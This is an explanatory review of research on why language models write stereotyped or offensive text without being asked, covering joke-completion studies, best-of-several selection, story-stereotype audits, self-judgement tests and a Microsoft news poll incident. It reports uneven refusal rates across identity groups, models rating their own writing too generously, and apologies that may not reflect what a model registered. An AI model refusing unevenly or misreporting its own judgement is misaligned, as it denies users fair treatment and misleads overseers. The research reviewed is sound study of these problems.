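Instructions and training choices can explain why a model will produce offensive text, but they explain less well what it writes when nobody has mentioned offence. For example, a user might ask for a short comic sketch about a hotel guest and a cleaner, and the model might make the cleaner a foreigner who is funny because she speaks bad English. The user didn't ask for a stereotype, and the developer may have explicitly forbidden them.

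The fourth view is more informative when it attributes the text to a particular choice that someone could have made differently, such as the instruction for Grok to match a thread's tone. A supporter could correctly point out that the developer also chose the training text. But if every consequence of the training text counts as a decision, the view becomes as hard to refute as the role-play view.

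OpenAI's account of why its models depart from the Model Spec supports this narrower version. Training can fall behind changes to the rules, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly when circumstances change. In such cases the model's behaviour conflicts with what the company decided, so researchers have to examine what the model learned to explain it, and the other three views become relevant again.

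In July 2025, Grok also produced offensive text in response to a harmless question. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier scandal, in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the problem to this search, not to an instruction to offend.

xAI responded with a new instruction telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Instructions can therefore suppress offensive text that they did not cause. The same would be true of the hotel sketch: telling the model to avoid stereotypes might improve the cleaner's lines, but it would not explain why the model had reached for the stereotype in the first place.

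## Whether asking for humour pushes models towards offence

A request for comedy may be part of the reason a model turns the cleaner in a hotel sketch into a stereotype. If offence is an easy way to get a laugh, asking a model to be funny or rewarding it for funny replies could make offensive text more likely.

### Why a stereotype makes an easy punchline

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* (2006), the leading theory of humour is that people laugh at incongruity, something that clashes with what they expected. Cabinet (2005) traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that a speaker can get a laugh by setting up an expectation and then surprising the audience. Kant developed the theory in 1790. He described laughter as arising from "the sudden transformation of a strained expectation into nothing" (quoted in USU Philosophy's *Kant, transcendental funny man*, 2012).

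People can find a surprise funny even when nobody is hurt or mocked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes experiments in which Lambert Deckers had people lift several identical weights and then one that was much heavier or lighter. Most of them laughed.

A punchline has to break an expectation and still make sense immediately. A stereotype helps because the audience already knows it, so the writer can switch to it without setting it up. An insult is simpler still, since it breaks the expectation that people will be polite. In one joke from the experiment described below, a model used "bar" to mean both a standard and a pub, and used the stereotype of the drunken Irish as the reason to bring up a pub.

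Older theories give cruelty a larger role. Hobbes thought people laugh from "sudden glory" when they notice they are better off than someone else. Freud thought most jokes release hostility or sexual desire that people usually repress. If either is right, the cruelty in a cruel joke may itself be funny, not only a shortcut to surprise. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* (2022) also criticises the incongruity theory because "incongruity" is so broad a term that people can find some in any joke after the fact. To test the theory on language models, researchers need to measure surprise separately from funniness.

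### Ten thousand harmless setups

*Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) attempted this on a large scale, starting with over 540,000 jokes from Reddit, each split into a setup and a punchline. A classifier picked out the jokes that contained stereotypes. The researchers removed their punchlines, discarded any setup that the classifier still flagged, and sampled 10,000 of the rest. Any stereotype in a finished joke should then have come from the model that wrote the new punchline.

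The study tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: three from the OLMo-2 family, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The plain prompt asked the model to complete the joke from its setup in under 50 words, "making the whole thing funny". Other prompts also told it to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams or Joan Rivers. The models wrote five punchlines for each setup and prompt, about 15 million jokes in total.

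The researchers rated the jokes in two ways:

| Quality | Specialised model | General language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | Predicts the logarithm of the joke's Reddit upvotes plus one | Not funny, amusing or hilarious |
| Stereotypes | Classifier trained on examples of stereotypes | None, subtle or strong |
| Toxicity | Classifier trained to detect hateful text | None, mild or severe |

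With the plain prompt, the classifier found stereotypes in 54.9% of the jokes. This is weak evidence of how often models use stereotypes in ordinary jokes, because Dogra and colleagues deliberately took every setup from a joke with a stereotyped punchline, to give the models a chance to produce stereotypes. A setup can lead naturally to a stereotype without containing one, and the models may also have seen some of the original jokes in pretraining and partly remembered how they ended. Comparisons between prompts are more informative than the overall rate, since the setups stayed the same.

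### Speaking like a comedian

Averaged over the six models, the comedian personas had these effects:

| Share of jokes rated | Plain prompt | Comedian persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypical, by classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypical, by model judge | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, by classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, by model judge | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Toxicity rose by nearly 5 percentage points on both measures. The evidence on stereotypes is weaker, because the rate measured with the model judge barely changed on average and fell from 56.7% to 53.9% in OLMo-2 13B.

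The classifier rated about seven in ten of the plain jokes toxic, and the judge about one in three. That gap is far larger than the difference between prompts. At least one measure must be badly wrong, or the two must define toxicity very differently. The increase between prompts is more believable than either total, because it appeared on both measures.

The increase may reflect accurate imitation rather than models becoming careless when they play comedians. The list included Don Rickles, who was famous for insulting his audience, so a good imitation of him should contain more insults. The role-play view would explain this as a change of character, but a model that simply followed the prompt would produce the same result. Rates for each comedian would help separate a general effect of comedy from accurate impressions of a few abrasive performers.

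### Whether harmful jokes score as funnier

For each setup, Dogra and colleagues kept whichever of the five punchlines had the highest humour score. These jokes scored 0.834 on average with no stereotype, 0.869 with a subtle one and 0.891 with a strong one. Average humour scores also rose with toxicity, from 0.844 to 0.863 and then 0.900. Both increases are about 7%, though in individual models they reached 10% for stereotypes and 20% for toxicity.

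These differences are small. The score is a logarithm, so the rise from 0.834 to 0.891 means an increase from about 1.3 to 1.4 upvotes if the logarithm is natural, or from 5.8 to 6.8 if it is base 10. The scorer was also imprecise. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the real scores, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's preference may reflect the tastes of the Reddit users it learned from. Other audiences might react differently. Participants in *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, accepted jokes about individuals' failings but found jokes aimed at social groups unacceptable.

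Dogra and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 with the same main figures, but they make a stronger causal claim in the published version. They argue that because each setup had several punchlines, the comparison works like a matched pair, with a stereotyped and an unstereotyped ending to the same joke. But the averages above include only the winning punchline for each setup, so they compare endings to different jokes. If some setups are both funnier and more likely to attract a stereotype, the same pattern would appear even if stereotypes added nothing to the humour.

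The published version also added a breakdown by type of stereotype for OLMo-2 13B, which complicates the main finding because the scorer did not give higher scores to bigoted jokes in general. Jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest average score, 0.780. Jokes with religious stereotypes averaged 0.747, about the same as jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it (0.746), and jokes with racial stereotypes had the lowest average, 0.612.

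The model judge showed a clearer preference for toxic jokes. It rated 62.1% of non-toxic jokes hilarious, compared with 90.5% of mildly toxic ones and 83.0% of severely toxic ones. It gave the same rating to 68.7% of jokes with no stereotype, 67.9% of those with a subtle one and 80.9% of those with a strong one. Yet jokes with strong stereotypes made up 18.4% of both the jokes it rated hilarious and those it rated not funny. The overall correlation with humour was only 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity.

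### Serious headlines and satirical ones

Testing whether asking for humour causes offence requires comparing funny text with serious text on the same subject. Dogra and colleagues came closest to this, using an existing set of news headlines that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had rewritten as satire. The set included people's ratings of how funny the rewrites were.

| Share containing stereotypes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral |
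| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original serious headlines | 8.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Satirical versions | 18.3% | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| Satire that people found funny | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| Satire that people found unfunny | 15.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% |

Satire contained more stereotypes than serious news in all three cases, and funny satire contained more than unfunny satire. This is the study's most direct evidence linking humour to stereotypes, and it doesn't depend on Reddit users' tastes. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 82, 94 and 99 headlines. For GPT-4, that would mean 8 of 39 funny headlines contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of 55 unfunny ones. Journalists wrote the serious headlines and models wrote the satire, so differences between the writers could also explain part of the increase.

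The toxicity ratings for the same headlines are hard to trust. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated between 81.7% and 82.8% of the original news headlines as toxic. It may have counted reports of violence or scandal as abuse. With ordinary news rated toxic this often, a rise to 89.0% for GPT-3.5's satire or a fall to 77.8% for Mistral's is very weak evidence of how offensive the satire was.

### Picking the funniest of several jokes

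A program that writes several jokes and keeps the one with the highest humour score can amplify a small preference for offensive jokes. Kim and Chilton (2025), in *AI Humor Generation*, built such a program for Instagram captions. It generates many captions from different comic angles, then has a language model acting as a "Gen-Z humor expert" rank them and return the best five.

Suppose one in ten of a model's punchlines is bigoted, and a scorer always prefers a bigoted punchline to a harmless one. If the program writes five punchlines independently, it will return a bigoted one unless all five are harmless:

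chance of a bigoted joke = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The model still writes bigoted punchlines 10% of the time, but users now see one 41% of the time. With 20 punchlines to choose from, the figure would be 88%.

Real scorers favour bigoted punchlines less strongly. If a bigoted punchline were only twice as likely to be chosen as any given harmless one, the program would return one about 16% of the time when choosing from five. The score differences that Dogra and colleagues measured suggest a rate closer to 16% than to 41%. Post-training makes well-rated replies more probable, so it could have a similar effect over time if raters judged jokes only on how funny they were.

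This process can occur without any intention to offend, and even if the model internally represented every bigoted punchline it wrote as harmful, the scorer would still select them. Dogra and colleagues therefore recommend judging jokes on safety as well as humour. In the example, a reliable filter could discard the bigoted punchlines before scoring. It would almost always leave a joke to return, since all five would be bigoted only once in 100,000 attempts. Making the filter reliable is the hard part. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard that ranks models by how funny their jokes are, leaves the people who adapt its method to moderate offensive content.

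### Whether offensive punchlines are surprising

If stereotypes are funny because they break expectations, stereotyped punchlines should be harder to predict. Dogra and colleagues measured this with two averages over the n tokens of a punchline. Surprisal is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in the punchline:

S = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | setup and earlier tokens)

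Here yᵢ is the i-th token and Σ means "add up". This is the same penalty that pretraining uses, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Uncertainty, or entropy, measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread at each point, whichever token came next:

U = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_w P(w | setup and earlier tokens) × log P(w | setup and earlier tokens)

The inner sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, a model completing "Their defence is like a" gave "sieve" a probability of 0.6, "revolving" 0.3 and "funeral" 0.1. The uncertainty is about 0.90 and would rise to 1.10 if the three words were equally likely. The surprisal depends instead on the word the model wrote, so it is low for "sieve" and high for "funeral".

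Dogra and colleagues expected harmful punchlines to be less probable because of the models' safety training. Average uncertainty did rise, from 2.74 for jokes without stereotypes to 2.93 for jokes with strong ones. With natural logarithms, that is like choosing among 19 equally likely tokens instead of 15. But surprisal rose in only half the models:

| Average surprisal | No stereotype | Subtle | Strong |
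| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three OLMo-2 models | 2.83 | 2.79 | 2.76 |
| Three other models | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.75 |

In the OLMo-2 models, stereotyped punchlines were slightly easier to predict than other punchlines. This fits the sceptics' view, that models write stereotypes because their training text contained so many similar jokes, better than the idea that a stereotype works as a surprise. A person hearing the joke may still be surprised, since listeners don't usually expect bigotry in polite conversation.

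The differences are small and may have little to do with humour. Dogra and colleagues accept that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of writing, and suggest repeating the test on text that isn't meant to be funny. Surprisal alone is also a poor measure of comic surprise, because a random word at the end of a joke would score very highly without being funny.

Surprisal varied less regularly with toxicity. It rose from 2.63 for non-toxic jokes to 3.19 for mildly toxic ones, then fell to 2.81 for severely toxic ones, so the mildly toxic punchlines were the least expected.

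### Asking for a joke that doesn't offend

Dogra and colleagues also told two of the models to complete the same setups "without being offensive". If the models had been using offence as a deliberate style, the instruction should have removed most of it.

| Model | Prompt | Stereotypical | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 13B | Plain | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | No offence | 51.6% | 46.3% |
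| Ministral 8B | Plain | 60.9% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 8B | No offence | 43.9% | 26.1% |

The instruction reduced stereotypes by 9 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other, but hardly changed toxicity. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes. The published version adds that for many setups, a model may have no likely way to be funny without being toxic.

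Other explanations are possible. If the toxicity judge often flags harmless text, as it seems to have done with the news headlines, no instruction could bring its ratings close to zero. The setups also still pointed towards stereotypes. And a small model may fail to identify which jokes the instruction rules out. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) had models sort 2,000 English jokes into harmful and safe. Llama 3.1 8B, another of the six models in the main experiment, classified 63.9% correctly, compared with the 54% it would have scored by labelling every joke harmful. GPT-5.2 scored 90.3%, so a stronger model might follow the same instruction much better.

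### Making pictures funnier

A study of images suggests that the effect of humour depends on which group is the target. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni (2025) had two assistants, who didn't know the hypothesis, ask ChatGPT for pictures of people doing everyday activities, then ask it to make each picture "funnier". They used 150 descriptions and repeated the process, which gave 600 images.

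The funnier pictures contained more stereotyped portrayals of people who were old, heavy or visually impaired. A person reading a book, for example, might become a caricature of an old person in thick glasses. But women and racial minorities appeared less often, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Saumure suggested that developers had corrected for the most politically sensitive biases and neglected others.

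This supports the idea that a request for humour can bring in stereotypes that nobody mentioned. It is weaker evidence about written jokes, because the changes seemed to come mainly from the image generator, DALL-E, rather than the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it. The researchers also tested only one system.

### Jokes and frontier models

Dogra and colleagues used no frontier model in their main experiment. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested five that were current in early 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The models played Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available, and the cards are often offensive. The prompt allowed profanity and political incorrectness. Each model chose from ten cards in 4,947 rounds that people had already played, and played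 every round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

These models chose cards about race, gender, disability and other identities less often than people did (3% to 5% of choices, against 10%), which suggests that funniness did not pull them towards bigotry. All the models except GPT-5.2 chose more bodily humour than people did (31% to 40%, against 21%) and more sexual humour (29% to 38%, against 24%).

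Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the difference. If so, a program that used one of these models to pick the funniest joke might favour crude jokes over bigoted ones. But choosing a card is easier than writing a joke, and a card about identity isn't necessarily demeaning. The models' choices were also a poor guide to what people found funny. They matched the human player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, whereas choosing the most popular card would have matched it 19% of the time.

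Models behave differently again when a user explicitly asks for mockery. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes in which a member of one group made fun of another, then swapped the groups. They measured the difference in refusals:

asymmetry = |refusal rate when A mocks B − refusal rate when B mocks A|

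Claude 3.5 Haiku refused requests for jokes in which a wealthy person mocked a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than requests for the reverse, and GPT-4o did so 58.8 points more often. The gap in Grok 4 was only 3.8 points, though it reached 25.0 for jokes between Black and White people. A small gap doesn't show that a model is permissive, because a model that refused every request would have no gap.

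Kim and colleagues argue that the models rely on identity labels instead of judging the whole request, and that they should refuse malicious jokes whichever group is the target. Some difference in treatment is defensible, since mocking people for being poor can do more harm than mocking people for being rich. But a model that relied only on the labels would handle a poor comedian's affectionate joke about her own family badly if the user didn't mention who she was.

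## Whether models recognise harm in their own text and in its setting

Researchers can test whether a model recognises harm in its own writing by showing it the output and asking. Models often condemn text they produced themselves, which may be evidence that they recognise the harm. Their answers depend on whether researchers show them a single story, a summary of thousands of stories, or a joke with a note of who told it to whom.

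### Stereotypes spread over thousands of stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models for stories of about 200 words. Each request specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to a job interview. The model chose the rest. The requests covered 79 character facts in 10 languages, with translations by native speakers, and produced about 650,000 stories.

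Three models, two of which had also written stories for the study, then read each story and recorded the main character's age, religion, income, job and other attributes, 19 in all. The researchers looked for facts that occurred together more often than chance would explain. They kept a pair only if its "lift" was at least 2:

lift = share of characters with fact B among those with fact A ÷ share with fact B among all characters

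For example, ten of the models linked high income with being Jewish, with a lift of about 3.5. If 2% of all characters were Jewish, about 7% of high-income characters would be.

Combining all the languages gave 784 pairs. The researchers recruited 247 people in the UK, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each pair received about eight ratings, and the 118 pairs (15%) with a median of at least 4 counted as harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with jobs in the arts, and three linked women with administrative jobs. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairs. Larger models produced no fewer harmful pairs than smaller ones, and models that users rank highly produced slightly more.

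The request probably raised these numbers, because it called for many details of the character's background, including religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which someone who wants a story about a chess player wouldn't normally ask for. Some of the 118 pairs also seem far from bigotry, such as the link between poor health and disability, which every model produced.

### Models that condemn what they produce

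Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models the same questions, three times for each pair. The people and the models both rated 1,580 pairs, including those that appeared only in particular languages. The models' average ratings put the pairs in a similar order to the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.62. Individual models agreed less closely with people. On a slightly different measure, they ranged from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59, compared with 0.64 for the models' average ratings.

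In their online summary, Le Jeune and colleagues report that every model rated some of the pairs it produced as harmful, and that models and people agreed on whether a pair was harmful or benign in 77% of cases. By comparison, among the 784 pairs, calling every pair benign would have matched the human panel's judgement 85% of the time.

Models rated stereotypes about age, education, employment, income, religion and immigration as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on the five-point scale. They rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful, by 0.12 points, and those about being transgender or cisgender by 0.15. Le Jeune and colleagues note that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training.

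These differences are small, and some of the underrating may come from how models use the scale, since they gave the top score only a third as often as people did. But the contrast between gender and social class remained after the researchers adjusted for how harsh each rater was. Education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful pairs. A developer who relied on a model to check its own stories would therefore get the weakest check on some of the stereotypes the model writes most often.

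### What there is to recognise in one story

The people and models in this comparison judged statements about patterns, for example that low-income characters had only a basic education more often than other characters did. They did not judge any stories, so the comparison does not show that the models recognised that a story was harmful and wrote it anyway.

A single story about a rich Jewish lawyer may contain nothing objectionable, and a model that never wrote one would be treating Jewish people unfairly in a different way. The harm comes from repeating the same combination across many stories. Each model wrote each story in response to a separate request, without the others in its input, so it had no way to notice the repetition. Unlike a novelist, who can look back over earlier books, a model can check for such patterns only if someone gives it its previous stories.

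A model may give "Jewish" a higher probability when a story begins with a wealthy man than when it begins with a poor one. This bias is present in the probabilities every time, whichever word the model then picks, but the finished story shows only the word it picked. To recognise the bias in a single story, the model would need some knowledge of its own probabilities, which it couldn't get from reading the story.

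A statement about a pattern can also leave out relevant details of the stories. Raters considered it harmful to link Christian characters with a basic education. In the English stories, 46% of the Christian characters came from South or Central America, 78% had low incomes, and nearly half were immigrants. Le Jeune and colleagues concluded that the stereotype was really about Latin American migrants, which neither a person nor a model could have worked out from the statement alone.

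Models may still have some usable knowledge of stereotypes while they write. In a smaller experiment, telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of pairs that appeared in at least two models from 393 to 327. Harmful pairs fell from 94 to 81, a drop small enough to be chance. A request for "fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful pairs at 94. The specific instruction gave the models something to avoid in each story, even though they had no access to the overall pattern.

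A better test of recognition would ask a model whether one of its own stories contains a harmful stereotype, then ask the same question about a hundred of its stories together. If the model flagged a stereotype only in the hundred, its failure to object while writing each story would be unsurprising. If it flagged one in the single story, there would have been something for it to recognise while it was writing.

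### Less than half a word per bedtime story

Some patterns are too faint to see in one text. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. They varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin but kept both the same within each comparison. They collected 62,873 usable stories and counted words from published lists, including words for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and closeness to others).

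| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |

In a 150-word story, the difference in agency words is about 0.4 of a word. Neither a parent reading the story nor a model rereading its own text could detect that. The balance between agency and communion still shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough stories to analyse, though in one the shift was too small to be sure of.

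Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories and agreed well with one another. The word counts matched their judgements closely only for warmth, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.25 for agency. Readers therefore did not reliably see a more active hero in a story with more agency words. Muthukumarana and colleagues treat the counts as differences in wording for this reason, and do not claim that the stories harmed any child.

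They gave the same pairs to GPT Astra-6, a recent OpenAI model, which missed much of what the human reviewers noticed. Its agreement with them was between 0.18 and 0.36 on four of the criteria, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This test is more direct than the one in *StereoTales*, because the model read the stories themselves, two at a time.

Filters that check one text at a time have the same weakness. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) analysed 450,000 completions from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The sexual violence that was common in GPT-2's text about women had disappeared by GPT-4. Over the same period, positive themes such as caregiving increased more in text about men than in text about women. Three toxicity classifiers did not flag this content. The gap in how favourably the models portrayed the groups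 tended to be larger in newer models (a correlation of 0.55). Wyer and colleagues say that toxicity scores fell as this harm grew, but the fall was too weak to distinguish from chance (a correlation of −0.23).

### Judging a single text

A cruel joke is easier to recognise as harmful than a pattern across many texts, because a reader can often see what is wrong with the joke from one copy. Researchers began testing whether models could detect this kind of harm long before chatbots became popular. In 2021, Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze gave models a text, asked whether it contained something such as a threat, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a method they called self-diagnosis. The larger models were fairly good at it and the smallest were poor.

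Schick and his colleagues then used the same ability to change what the models wrote. They calculated the next word's probabilities twice, once normally and once after an instruction that encouraged, for example, threatening text. If the instruction made a word more likely, they lowered that word's probability in the normal version. The models wrote less toxic text without further training. They already contained information that could reduce the toxicity, but it was not enough without the change in procedure.

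In 2022, Anthropic used a similar idea in a training method called Constitutional AI. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. A less harmful rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly identified what was wrong with its original answer.

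Both methods depend on a model being better at judging harmful text than at avoiding it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) described the opposite gap. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at writing an answer but worse at picking the right answer from a list, and on 7 this was true of both models. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were about something else entirely, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

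The researchers also questioned the models about their own writing. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed, without testing this, that people could answer such questions about their own stories. In a similar example from *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong.

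Those models are now old, and the tasks had nothing to do with offence, but the results show that a model can be good at writing and bad at judging, or the reverse. One model might write a skilful roast but be unable to identify which line goes too far. Another might identify the line when asked, even though that judgement had no effect while it was writing. A reminder to check for cruelty could help only the second model.

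Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether newer models agree with themselves. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a concept. They then asked the same model whether the result had that property. Since a model could agree with itself by luck, they adjusted the scores:

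adjusted agreement = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Even recent models don't always apply a concept the same way when they write and when they judge. Their average self-agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.89 when they had to give one valid example but only 0.60 when they had to list several. On this scale, a model that agrees with itself on 90% of yes-or-no questions, where chance would give 50%, scores 0.8.

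But greater consistency was not always better. In a medical test, the more consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Similarly, a model that rates mocking people for leaving school early as harmless could write such a joke, approve it afterwards and score perfectly for consistency. *StereoTales* gives some reason to expect this, because it found that models underrated the harm of stereotypes about education.

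Models may also rate their own writing too generously. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, used GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both writers and judges. Compared with human scores, the judges scored their own writing and that of related models more generously than other models' writing. The effect was too small to change the ranking of the twelve models, and the test measured quality rather than offence. This bias is still a good reason to have a different company's model check a joke, though that model may miss the same problems.

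### The same joke from a different speaker

All these tests judge a text by its words, but some jokes are cruel only because of who tells them to whom. Kim and colleagues, who found that models refuse some jokes more readily when the speaker belongs to a more privileged group, also tested how models judge jokes that already exist. They took 400 jokes that mentioned no social group and told the model that one person had said the joke to another. The model had to decide whether the speaker's intention was malicious, benign or uncertain, which scored 1, −1 and 0. The researchers then swapped the speaker and the listener:

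bias = average over all the jokes of (score when A tells B − score when B tells A)

Suppose that models call 60% of the jokes malicious and 40% benign when a rich person tells them to a poor one, and the reverse when the poor person tells them. The average scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so the bias is 0.4, close to the real figure for wealth, 0.397. The effect was largest for disability. On average, five models called 46.2% of the jokes malicious when an able-bodied person told them to a physically disabled one, and 21.4% when the roles were reversed.

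The effect was stronger when the jokes made fun of a group that neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to. Models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told them to a Black listener, but 44.3% when a Black speaker told them to a White listener.

The models therefore respond to the setting, not only to offensive words. But the setting in this test consisted of two labels, and the models treated them as if they revealed the speaker's motives. They rarely chose "uncertain", which would often have been the most sensible answer about an ordinary joke between two strangers. Kim and colleagues want models to say so when they lack information, or to ask for more. They do not argue that models should treat every speaker identically, since the same words can mean different things from different people.

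In another test, the models wrote the listener's reply, and GPT-4o scored how well the listener had taken the joke, from 1 to 5. This time, some prompts described the relationship between speaker and listener. When the speaker belonged to a privileged group and the listener did not, the replies GPT-4o wrote scored 3.9 if the two were friends and 3.0 if an employee was joking with a boss. Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies scored 2.2 and 1.6. Both models treated the joke as more acceptable between friends. A model would need to make this kind of distinction to recognise the difference between a joke shared by nurses and the same joke in a card to a patient's widow.

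However, the prompt specified the relationship. A user who asks for a joke about hospital food may not mention the widow. A model that then writes something cruel has not failed to recognise the harm in the setting, because it was never given the setting, though it might still be at fault for not asking who the card was for. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle such cases better.

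### A poll beside a report of a death

In October 2023, a woman was found dead at a school in Sydney, and Microsoft's news service, Microsoft Start, republished the Guardian's report. According to Information Age's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article*, an automatically generated poll next to the report asked readers why they thought the woman had died, with murder, accident and suicide as the choices.

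Neither the Guardian nor its staff had written the poll, but many readers blamed the newspaper, and some wanted it to fire the journalist. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023), Microsoft described such polls as "Microsoft-generated". It switched them off for all news articles and said it was investigating. The Guardian's chief executive, Anna Bateson, called the poll an inappropriate use of generative AI. Neither company identified the model in these reports, so we can learn little about any particular model from this case.

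The poll was awful because the woman was real and her family might see strangers voting on how she died. It contained no insult or swear word, and a similar question would be fine in a quiz about a detective novel. Unlike a model with no information about the widow, this system evidently had some of the relevant facts, because the question mentioned a woman's death.

The system may simply have had to write a poll for every article, with no option to write none, so the poll doesn't show that it weighed the setting and got it wrong. Microsoft said that a poll should not have appeared beside such an article. A rule against polls on reports of deaths would have prevented this one, even if the model didn't recognise the harm. Design choices therefore explain the episode at least as well as a failure by the model to understand what it wrote. To distinguish between these explanations, Microsoft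 could have given the same model the article and the poll and asked whether they belonged together.

### How far people agree about offence

Few people would defend that poll, but most jokes and stereotypes cause much more disagreement. In *StereoTales*, different people's ratings of the same pair typically had a standard deviation of 1.00 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.61 for the models' ratings. The models' closer agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate, since they may have learned similar opinions from similar text.

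Disagreement limits how well any model can score. With about eight ratings per pair, a different eight people would have given a somewhat different average. The figures that Le Jeune and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of the effect. The variance due to the choice of raters is about 1.00² ÷ 7.9, or 0.13. The total variance of the average ratings across all the pairs is 0.59², or 0.35. Even a model that perfectly predicted the opinion of the whole population could then expect a correlation of only about:

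highest expected correlation = √(1 − 0.13 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.8

The models' combined score of 0.64 on this measure is therefore better than it looks. Some of the remaining gap is due to the small number of raters and would shrink with more of them.

More raters would not help if people really disagree. One pair that counted as harmful linked living in the countryside with being retired, yet its average rating was only 2.9, slightly below the middle of the scale. Seven raters could produce that result with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The median is 4, so the pair counts as harmful although three of the seven disagree, and the study would mark a model wrong for agreeing with those three. If one rater changed a 4 to a 3, the pair would no longer count as harmful.

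Leaving out disputed cases also changes the results. *DisaBench* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful replies to prompts about disability. The rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision and 17.5% for those about neurodivergence and learning disabilities. Among only the replies that raters agreed on, the rates were 38.2% and 12.8%, so the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 25. Disputed replies may also be the ones that depend most on context, so a test that drops them may leave out the hardest part of the problem.

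Harm ratings also depend on who the raters are. The *StereoTales* panel was about 90% White, and all of its members lived in the UK. Le Jeune and colleagues chose people from one country because they expected an international panel to disagree more, and they acknowledge that the panel may have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. A model that matched this panel perfectly would have learned what a group of UK residents finds harmful. That is useful, but the people a joke targets may see it differently. If the widow and seven other people rated the joke in her card, and only she found it harmful, the median rating would still be low.

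## Whether a model's account of its own text can be trusted

When a user complains that a chatbot's joke is cruel, the chatbot may apologise, defend the joke or say it was being ironic. The model writes this reply the same way it wrote the joke, by predicting what comes next, but its input now includes the complaint. The reply may therefore not report what the model had in mind, even if it sounds as though it does.

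### Why an apology is weak evidence

A model that receives an angry message is likely to apologise or defend itself, because its pretraining text contains many examples of people responding to accusations in these ways. In post-training, raters may also prefer a chatbot that admits its mistakes. A model could therefore write a moving apology even if its internal activity had not registered the harm when it wrote the joke.

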